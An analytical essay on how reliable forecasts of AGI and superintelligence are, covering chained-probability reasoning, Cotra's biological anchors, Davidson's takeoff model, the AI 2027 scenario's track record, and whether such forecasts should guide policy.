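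METR also listed reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. The benchmark scores behind it come from tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look faster by comparison. But the speed-up could also grow as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it had no confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that no major obstacle will slow progress, which METR was unsure about.

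### Chains of conditions

Some forecasters break the path to superintelligence into steps and multiply the probabilities. Suppose someone estimates a 70% chance of AGI by 2035. If it arrives, they estimate a 60% chance that AI will be doing most AI research by 2038, and if that happens too, a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2040. The chance that all three happen is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21. The table shows how this result changes if all three estimates are wrong by 0.1 in the same direction.

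| Chain up to | Estimate | Range | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 0.70 | 0.60–0.80 | 1.3 |
| AI does most AI research | 0.42 | 0.30–0.56 | 1.9 |
| superintelligence | 0.21 | 0.12–0.34 | 2.8 |

By the end of the chain, the forecaster can no longer say whether superintelligence by 2040 has a one-in-eight or a one-in-three chance, even though the range is hardly wider in percentage points than at the start. If the errors were independent, some would cancel, and the result would typically lie between about 0.15 and 0.27. But a forecaster who is too cautious about one step is probably too cautious about the others, so the wider range is more realistic.

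Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, considers the whole method unsound and calls it the "multiple-stage fallacy". Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall (0.5⁶ is 1.6%). By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. With two stages left, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

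Yudkowsky thinks Silver failed to imagine what he would believe after seeing Trump pass four difficult stages. Anyone who does that is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance of passing the fifth should be much higher. Yudkowsky does not object to a low forecast in itself, since Trump's success surprised many people.

The same applies to AI if one hidden fact affects every stage. Suppose there is an even chance that current methods are good enough to reach superintelligence, and that each of three stages has a 90% chance of success if they are and a 10% chance if they are not. Each stage on its own has a 50% chance, so treating the stages as independent gives a 12.5% chance that all three succeed. The correct figure is 36.5% (0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³), because after two successes current methods would almost certainly be good enough, which raises the chance of a third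 success to 89%.

Chains also leave out other routes to the same outcome. In the example about 2040, people might still be doing most of the research in 2038 and build a superintelligence by 2040 anyway. If that has a 20% chance, it adds 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.056. AGI might also arrive in 2036 and lead to superintelligence within four years. If superintelligence by 2040 has a 10% chance when AGI has not arrived by 2035, that adds another 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. Together, these routes raise the total from 21% to about 30%.

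Arbital adds that people prefer to assign middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. For example, ten steps at 70% each have a combined probability of less than 3%, even though 70% seems generous for each step.

These are good reasons to distrust the inputs, but multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each one is conditional on all the steps before it. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, treats the fallacy as a way a predictive model can go wrong. Yudkowsky goes further and recommends never reasoning this way, which seems too strong, because an outcome can't be more likely than a step it requires. For example, superintelligence by 2040 can't be more likely than AGI by 2040.

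Listing routes instead of steps can mislead just as badly in the other direction. Someone who gives each of five routes to superintelligence a 15% chance and adds the chances together gets 75%. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 56%. If all five depend on the same breakthrough, it may be as low as 15%.

Yudkowsky's point about correlation is probably his most important objection for AI, because every stage involves the same methods, chips and companies. Multiplying separately guessed probabilities for each stage is therefore likely to give too low a result. Correlation also makes the date of superintelligence less certain. Suppose the typical error is eight years for the arrival of AGI and six years for the wait from AGI to superintelligence. If the errors are independent, the typical error for the date of superintelligence is √(8² + 6²) = 10 years. If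 a late AGI also tends to mean a slow takeoff, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors, the typical error rises to about 12 years.

### When the model itself is wrong

All these ranges assume that the forecaster is using the right kind of model. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for the chance that the argument behind a probability is flawed. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

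P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A published forecast gives only P(X | A), the probability of an event X if the forecast's argument A is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance that the catastrophe happens if the report is flawed, the real risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure.

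An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations, and Ord and colleagues give examples of each. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because he did not know about radioactivity, which produces additional heat, and the accepted age is now about 4.5 billion years. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

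Kelvin's range measured how much his answer varied within his model, but not how wrong the model was. Forecasts of superintelligence can have the same problem, because a forecaster who runs a model of AI progress thousands of times with different inputs gets the same kind of range.

Ord and colleagues were writing about tiny probabilities, and they point out that the correction barely matters for ordinary ones, where it might change a 10% estimate to 10.001%. But they assumed that the argument was very likely to be sound, and nobody can assume that about a model of takeoff. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance of superintelligence by 2040, and the forecaster would otherwise say 20%. With 99.9% confidence in the model, the combined estimate is almost exactly 70%. With 50% confidence, it is 45%. If the forecaster thinks the 20% could be anything from 5% to 50%, the combined estimate at 50% confidence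 could be anywhere from 37.5% to 60%.

Forecasts of later stages depend on more models. Forecasting when AGI will arrive may require only one model, linking a measured trend to general ability. Forecasting superintelligence also requires a model of how much AI speeds up research and another of how much intelligence that research can produce. If each model independently had a 70% chance of being adequate, the chance that all three were adequate would be about 34%. Yudkowsky's point about correlation applies here too, because this calculation multiplies a chain of probabilities, but requiring another model can never make the whole argument more likely to be sound.

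A second argument for the same conclusion can help if it is independent of the first. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider for offering such arguments. The study argued that any tiny black holes would decay, and that they would be harmless even if they did not. It then checked the second claim against the survival of dense stars.

Independent forecasts are hard to produce, however. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares two standard ways to predict the cost of a technology, one based on time and the other on how much of it people have produced. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods erred in the same direction by a similar amount, so their agreement was little extra evidence that either was right.

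### Events with no precedent

Someone who distrusts a forecasting model normally uses a base rate instead. Finding one is already difficult for AGI and harder for what comes after, because nobody has seen a period in which machines did most of the research. Nobody can start checking forecasts of takeoff until AGI exists.

A forecast of the time between AGI and superintelligence depends largely on which comparison the forecaster chooses. The slow gains from electricity in American factories suggest decades, while the rapid rise in AI scores on the MATH benchmark suggests a few years. Each case resembles this transition in some respects, and no data show which resemblance matters.

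Uncertainty grows with each stage. Today's systems provide some evidence about AGI, and the first years of AGI will provide evidence about takeoff. Until then, a forecast about the world after superintelligence needs assumptions about two periods that nobody has observed.

### Trends that have lasted

Technology has often been more predictable than this suggests. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected cost data on 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer. From each possible year in the record, they extended the trend of the previous five years and compared the result with actual costs. They made 6,391 forecasts this way, looking up to 20 years ahead.

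Their model is a random walk with drift. The logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. For a forecast τ years ahead based on m past yearly changes, the squared error grows roughly in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from accumulated shocks and the second from error in estimating the trend, which matters more at long range and shrinks with more data. When the trend is estimated from seven past changes, the typical error ten years ahead is about three times the error two years ahead.

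The real errors grew as the formula predicted, so forecasters could calculate in advance how quickly uncertainty would grow with time. Farmer and Lafond left some technologies' sudden changes of trend in the data, but these were too small and too rare to spoil the forecasts. In 2015, they predicted that the price of solar panels would probably keep falling by about 10% a year, with only a 5% chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

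Computing hardware did especially well. The cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year over the 38 years in the data, a rate that reduces it about 150-fold in ten years. For transistors, the full version of the formula implies that about two thirds of ten-year forecasts should be within a factor of three of the true cost. That is little more than two years of progress, so a forecaster could have predicted ten years ahead, to within about two years, when transistors would reach a given cost.

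The record makes forecasts look somewhat more accurate than they would have been, because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement over the whole period. One was nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the start of the period would not have known which technologies to drop. The technologies that improved fastest also had the largest random shocks. At the longest lead times, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

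Still, this is good evidence that the cost of computing can be forecast well beyond the next few years, and Sarma and colleagues also consider trends in compute one of the more informative inputs to AI forecasts. Extrapolating hardware trends is therefore much safer than extrapolating task horizons, which have only seven years of data behind them. But Farmer and Lafond studied only costs. A good forecast of the cost of computing in 2036 would help estimate how much computing people could afford then, while predicting the date of superintelligence also requires knowing how much computing it needs.

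## How have detailed models of the later stages held up?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation human-level AI would need. Tom Davidson added a feedback loop to her approach in 2023, and in April 2025 a team led by Daniel Kokotajlo published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario that runs to superintelligence. Enough time has passed to check some inputs and early predictions of all three, but not the dates they give for the later stages.

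### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra wrote her report for Open Philanthropy, where she was a senior researcher, as Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts. It forecasts "transformative AI", which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method has four steps:

1. Estimate how many calculations it would take to train such an AI. Cotra used several comparisons with biology, which gave the report its usual name. One was the computation in a human brain, and another was all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. She gave each comparison a weight and combined them.
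2. Estimate how much computation a developer could afford each year, from the price of chips and companies' willingness to spend.
3. Estimate how quickly better algorithms make each calculation more useful. Multiplying this gain by the physical computation gives "effective compute".
4. Find the year in which the available effective compute reaches the requirement.

In the simplest version, effective compute grows by the same factor g every year. If a developer has C today and needs R, the wait in years is

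T = log(R/C) / log(g)

GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ calculations to train. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, puts AGI twelve orders of magnitude beyond that. It compares the 3.6-fold yearly growth that Cotra expected with the 10.7-fold growth that Epoch AI estimated from later data. Covering twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. Cotra's full model was more complicated than this calculation and gave a median of about 2050, but in it too, faster growth means AGI arrives sooner.

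Most of the error came from underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra expected them to become only about 30% more efficient each year, while the retrospective puts the real gain at 200%. She made a smaller mistake by leaving out the possibility that companies would train each model for longer. She was close on spending and on the price of computation, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres.

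Cotra's figure came mainly from one paper, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She suspected that progress on a broader task would be slower, so she assumed a halving time of about 2.5 years. She said she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Without her adjustment, the paper's figure would have implied gains of 68% a year, still far below 200%. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for only about 30% of the shortfall, and the choice of evidence accounts for the rest. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet was an easy task.

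In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) estimated a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median had moved ten years earlier, to about 2040, partly because AI had progressed faster than she expected and partly because she thought developers might be able to train transformative AI on short tasks, which takes less computation. She had also adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI, so the ten-year shift overstates how much her view of progress changed.

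One correction went in the opposite direction and, taken alone, makes AGI more expensive. Cotra had assumed that a model with N parameters (its adjustable numbers) needs training data in proportion to N^0.8. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that the data should grow in proportion to N, as she acknowledged in the discussion of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. A model 1,000 times larger would therefore need about four times as much data as her formula gave.

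Many critics had attacked the biological comparisons. Astral Codex Ten reports that these mattered surprisingly little, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain working on tasks of hours to days, barely changes the result. The simple formula helps explain this, because at 3.6-fold annual growth the requirement would have to be wrong by a factor of about 300,000 to move the date by ten years, as the error in the growth rate did.

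The blogger nostalgebraist came closer to the real weakness, arguing that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses. The main example was the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper, and a secondary one was algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra had used single values for key inputs instead of ranges, which made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median now considered typical on Astral Codex Ten.

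Other objections concerned the method. Yudkowsky expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, this has not happened so far. In *Biological Anchors external review*, Lin questioned whether the AI designs of 2022 could reach AGI.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that correcting the growth figures would have produced a very good forecast. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the hard part was estimating how many calculations it would take to train an AGI, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Neither side can prove its case yet, because nobody has trained an AGI. Correcting the growth figures makes the model fit the years since 2020 better, but its date for AGI still depends on an untested estimate of the calculations required.

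### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson's model keeps the idea of effective compute but lets AI speed up its own development. It works as a loop:

1. The effective compute of the largest training run determines what share of tasks AI can do, both in research and in the wider economy.
2. AI that does part of the research adds to the work of human researchers, so algorithms and chips improve faster.
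3. Useful AI also attracts investment, which pays for more chips.
4. The next model has more effective compute and can do a larger share of the tasks.

According to Astral Codex Ten, adding this loop moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

The length of the takeoff depends heavily on how much more effective compute it takes to go from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do all of them. Davidson's central estimate was 10,000 times as much, on top of the 100 times as much needed to get from 1% to 20%. He combined seven considerations, including how animal behaviour changes with brain size. Nobody has measured the true figure, since no AI can do every task.

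In *Takeoff speeds update*, Crox (2025) re-ran the model with newer figures. Effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year in Davidson's interactive version, while Epoch AI's data implied about 12-fold. Without help from AI, crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes ten years at the lower rate and less than four at the higher one. A gap 100 times wider would add five years at the lower rate but less than two at the higher one.

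Crox also changed the starting point. He assumed that companies could have automated 2.5% of AI research with the systems of late 2024. The two changes had these effects:

| Version of the model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original | about 2040 |
| with Epoch AI's growth figures | late 2034 |
| with Crox's estimate of current automation | 2032 |
| with both | late 2028 |
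| average of Crox's three scenarios (2026, 2027–2028 and 2035) | 2030 |

The estimate of current automation moves the date by eight years, more than the growth figures do, and it is largely a guess. Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible and admitted that data could hardly settle the question, though he found that the final date changed fairly little within that range. The guess lowered the estimated computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² calculations. The new date of 2030 depends on both this guess and the measured correction to the growth figures.

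In Crox's central scenario, AI can automate more than 20% of AI research by the end of 2026. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research in August, but that figure measures how much research AI led, while the scenario is about the share of tasks AI could automate. The fastest scenario, in which AI can do all economic work in 2026, has almost certainly failed.

The model's most dramatic prediction is for the period around full automation, when the effective compute of the best systems grows about ten-billion-fold in two years in Crox's central run. Nobody has observed anything that could confirm or refute this. Kannegieter, who reviewed Davidson's report, offered five arguments for later dates. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent researchers challenge the assumptions of such models and compare their predictions with outcomes, as scientists do with climate models, but they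 found no established system for doing this.

### The chain in AI 2027

Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024, wrote AI 2027 with the forecaster Eli Lifland, the blogger Scott Alexander and others. The scenario follows a fictional company called OpenBrain through four stages:

- A superhuman coder, in March 2027, does the work of the company's best programmers, but faster and more cheaply.
- A superhuman AI researcher also does the rest of the research, such as choosing which experiments to run.
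- A superintelligent AI researcher is far better at this than any person.
- A superintelligence, around the end of 2027, extends this lead to all other cognitive work.

One way the team dated the first stage was to extrapolate the trend in METR's task horizon to a length they considered sufficient. For each later stage, they estimated how long people would take to reach it from the previous one without AI, and then how much AI would speed up the work. If research runs 20 times faster, ten years of work takes six months. Both estimates were judgements, because no company had a superhuman coder to study. The assumed speed-up also grows from stage to stage, so an error at one stage affects the next.

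The AI 2027 team did not present 2027 as the year by which superintelligence was more likely than not. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* quotes a post by Kokotajlo saying that their estimates were later than 2027 by the time they published it.

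### titotal's critique and the next model

The critic titotal examined the team's timelines model and its code in 2025. One of titotal's main objections was to a version of the task-horizon trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. The critic thought the team had given too little reason for this shape, and that it made the forecast barely depend on how capable AI was at the start.

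Suppose the first doubling takes five months and the target is ten doublings away. Starting from a horizon 64 times shorter adds six doublings. That delays the target by 30 months if every doubling takes five months, but by only about eight months if each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Lifland released a revised model in June 2025. titotal accepted that it addressed some of the objections but thought most of them still stood. The original model's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland's own estimate was 2030 because he suspected that the model had unknown flaws.

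The team later replaced it with the AI Futures Model, which forecasts an "Automated Coder". A company has one when it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The first version still relied on task horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge "huge weaknesses" in this method. They don't know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upward.

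In August 2026 they added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on "coding uplift", which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. In the simple version of the uplift method, the extra speed, u − 1, doubles at a steady rate:

T = D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at the Automated Coder stage, and D is the doubling time. Kokotajlo estimated u at 2, U at 20 and D at five months. The extra speed, which is uplift minus 1, must grow from 1 to 19. That takes 21 months and puts the Automated Coder stage in May 2028.

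Today's uplift is hard to measure, however. A METR study found values of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4, which is probably too high. The formula gives May 2029 with an uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 with an uplift of 4.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him more confident. But he chose the parameters for all three. The team acknowledges that existing views may have influenced such choices, although the members mostly avoided looking at the results before choosing.

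### The authors' own grading

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule, such as coding agents that were useful but unreliable. Individual predictions varied a good deal:

| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, starting from 72% | 85% | 74.5% |
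| Leading company's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| Lead over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

METR's task horizon at an 80% success rate grew 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the original model. The AI Futures Project admits that its published graph contained an error, which is why the horizon grew only 0.66 times as fast as the curve shown there.

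The scenario's takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, and the takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, so their adjusted dates were mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The 65% figure is averaged by category so that computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, does not dominate. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

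A critic at the newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's contribution to research had reached only 17% of the predicted level, and that the 65% mainly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centres. That contribution drives everything in the scenario after the first stage, so it was arguably the most important measure. AI Futures Project (2026) replied that much of the gap came from a starting value that was too high. The team had published the scenario before METR found that AI tools slowed experienced developers, and had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. The high starting value therefore hid real gains during the year.

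The authors raised their estimate to about 75% in July 2026 and to 70–90% in August. These figures are not fully comparable with the first one. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* leaves out some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where progress had been slow. It also lists several misses:

- By mid-2026 the scenario had China combining its AI projects under state direction, and the team saw no sign of this.
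- OpenBrain could protect itself against criminal hackers, but the team doubted that real AI companies deserved the same rating.
- The survey the authors had chosen to measure public concern about AI showed no increase, which was their largest error.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, found that the scenario's predictions for mid-2025 were only about a month late. It also noted that these predictions were the easiest to verify.

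### Medians that moved later and then earlier

Kokotajlo's median moved from about 2027, when he began writing the scenario, to late 2029, and then back again. In January 2026 Antena 3, citing The Guardian, reported that the team had moved autonomous coding to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034. Within three months AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced a move in the other direction. These were the medians for an Automated Coder, with the middle 80% of each August forecast in brackets:

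| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 2029 | early 2030s |
| spring 2026 | mid-2028 | earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) |

In November, all the authors moved their dates earlier again. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher, a later stage than an Automated Coder, in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, even Kokotajlo had given this stage only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

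The main reason was METR's report on Anthropic. The team calculated from the twofold speed-up, and the 80% share of it that METR attributed to AI, that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 is about 1.7). Even in Kokotajlo's August version of the model, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4%. The team estimates that AI's effect on the pace of progress is now five months ahead of the scenario, whereas in February the related measure of research uplift was far behind.

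The size of the surprise depends on a very uncertain measurement. At the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives only about 1.2 for AI's part, which is what Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

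To update the forecast, the team kept its existing model and discarded the simulated futures that did not match METR's estimate. In the remaining futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. This is a sound way to use new evidence if the model has the right structure. But the remaining futures are a small and unusual minority, and if the structure is wrong, they may match METR's estimate for the wrong reasons. The team has looked for the cause of the model's failure but has not reached a firm conclusion.

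Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The latest date is based on employees' reports of how much AI helps them. According to Infobae, METR considered such reports very weak evidence. These included informal polls in which staff estimated that they worked up to 12 times faster with AI.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and OpenAI hired him a year later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said in 2025 that a reader who missed the publication date could mistake the scenario for a muddled but reasonable account of the years since.

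That praise came from a co-author of AI 2027 and is a general impression rather than a score. There were also misses. Second Thoughts quoted one of the AI 2027 authors as conceding that AI propaganda had been less effective than feared. The team replied that AI 2027 had not depicted such propaganda by mid-2026 and pointed readers to the 2021 scenario instead.

Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers are more likely to remember a scenario that proved accurate. Even so, getting the general course of events right was unusual at a time when paid forecasters badly underestimated language models. Kokotajlo's scenario stopped at 2026, and the sequel he had promised about 2027 and beyond did not appear until AI 2027. His good record therefore covers only the years before AI was expected to take over AI research.

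### Do accurate early steps support the later ones?

Most of AI 2027's predictions for 2025 extended existing trends in computing power, revenue and coding ability. Someone who expected AI to stall before it could do research alone might have made nearly the same predictions, so the success of these predictions is only weak evidence for one view over the other. A large failure would have been more informative. For example, if progress had been at 20% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months before the takeoff would have become almost nine years.

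METR's finding is more relevant, because the later steps depend on AI speeding up research. AI 2027 predicted a large speed-up, and many other forecasters did not. The finding makes the step from coder to researcher more believable, but it provides much less support for the step from superhuman researcher to superintelligence. How long that step takes depends on how much research remains, which nobody has measured, and how fast AI can do it. The only measurements of that speed are for a speed-up of about two, far below what the scenario assumes for its later stages.

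Cotra was right that more computing power would keep producing better AI, and nearly right about spending and prices. But Astral Codex Ten estimates that the date her model gave was about 20 years too late, mostly because of one input.

The detail in AI 2027 also makes the whole story unlikely to come true, since each added detail can turn out wrong. Lifland describes a trade-off, because specific statements are less likely to be right than vague ones but give people something definite to examine. For example, because AI 2027 was detailed, people could notice that AI's help with research was behind its schedule in February and ahead of it in November.

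Gary Marcus dismissed AI 2027 as a work of fiction, according to Antena 3. That is partly fair as a description of its form, since OpenBrain is invented and no one should expect events to follow the plot. But it doesn't refute the forecasts behind the story, which are probability distributions and much less definite than the title suggests. In August 2026, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder, the first major step toward the scenario's superintelligence, would arrive after October 2070.

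## What use is an unreliable forecast?

The teams behind the detailed models have moved their dates several times within a year, but governments, companies and research funders have to plan before the dates settle. They disagree about whether such forecasts should influence policy at all. Some planners use the forecasts to decide what to prepare for, without relying on any one date.

### The case against using the numbers

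The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They accept such estimates as academic work and think companies may find them helpful. But they think a government must justify limiting people's freedom, and that a forecaster's number does not provide that justification. Their example is restricting the open release of AI models, which would burden people now because of a speculative future risk.

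A forecaster could justify a probability with past cases, a theory or a personal record of accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for extinction by AI.

Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, and their answer might vary by 20% depending on which records they choose. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. The critic titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths so far to establish a trend, and that such a trend would describe only today's systems.

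A theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has directly observed the largest asteroid impacts, but scientists can estimate their frequency from thousands of small ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin harvests worldwide. The risk from AI depends on technology and government, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

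A good record might give some reason to trust a forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it can do so for rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. By their calculation, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell from the Brier scores which forecaster is better.

That figure assumes that the two people answer different questions, so luck hides the tiny gap between them. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 80,000 forecasts are enough. A test that uses only rare events needs even fewer. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events that are really one-in-a-million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if 1% were right, there would be only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of seeing none. So it is easier to detect that someone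 exaggerates rare risks than the essay suggests. But a forecaster who is accurate about 300 other rare events may still be wrong about AI.

A predicted date for superintelligence has most of the same weaknesses as a probability of extinction. Forecasts of nearer milestones are easier to defend, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept them if the milestone is meaningful. In 2024 Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but the question defined parity by graduate exam results, which they thought could not even show whether AI would replace workers.

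### Can anyone decide without a forecast?

Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that critics of these forecasts make forecasts too. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and they recommended policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Hickman asked how large the increase would be and which range of risks the policies are meant to cover.

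A decision not to act can also imply a probability. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a $20 billion loss if AGI arrived by 2030. A government that considers only the money should pay for it if it thinks the chance of AGI by then is above 5% (1/20). If it refuses, it is acting as if the chance were 5% or less, even if no official has written down a number. But a government might also refuse for other reasons, such as a belief that the measure violates people's rights, so a refusal does not always imply a forecast.

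Avoiding numbers creates its own problem, because people understand words such as "unlikely" very differently. But they also react differently to numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. They considered that figure about a thousand times too high for an optimist.

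Hickman also values forecasts because they change as evidence arrives. On Metaculus, the forecast probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021 and 45% in late January. It reached 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion and two days after a news article had said there would be no invasion. That probability was useful, but the question was settled within three months and wars have many precedents, so the example gives little reason to trust a forecast date for superintelligence.

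The unreliability of AI forecasts is not in itself a reason to expect AGI late, though some people treat it as one. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 2045 with a typical error of five years. If the errors follow a bell curve, AGI has about a 2% chance of arriving before 2035. If the typical error is instead 15 years, that chance rises to 25%, and so does the chance that AGI arrives after 2055. Anyone arguing for a later date needs separate evidence that forecasts are too early. Narayanan and Kapoor offer some evidence of bias in estimates of risk, since people who worry about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting.

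One reader of their essay argued similarly that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse, so a good policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high. Another reader noted that policymakers need to know how much an action would change the risk. The chance of an asteroid disaster might be low only because people would deflect the asteroid, in which case it would be a mistake to stop preparing. Scientists can calculate what the asteroid risk would be if nobody responded, but AI risk has no such baseline, because people build AI and companies already try to make it controllable so that it will sell.

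Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen under each policy. A forecast that an event has a 20% chance of happening is little help to officials who do not know whether their decision would change that chance.

### Planning for more than one date

In their 2026 report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues rate specific predicted dates as a weak signal and propose that governments treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. They think governments should prepare for an early arrival of AGI the way military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan. The planners prepare because such a war is plausible and would have grave consequences, without first agreeing on how likely it is.

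A shared forecast can also help people coordinate. The semiconductor industry based its plans on Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A widely accepted date for AGI might similarly help researchers plan safety work, although it could encourage companies to race.

*Driving in the Dark* (Danzig, 2011) had made the more radical proposal that the US Department of Defense assume its long-range predictions would probably be wrong, however credible they seemed. The department had designed armoured vehicles for a war with the Soviet Union and then used them in Iraq, where roadside bombs caused 50 to 80% of American deaths from mid-2005 to early 2008. It took more than two years to act on a request for vehicles that could better withstand the bombs.

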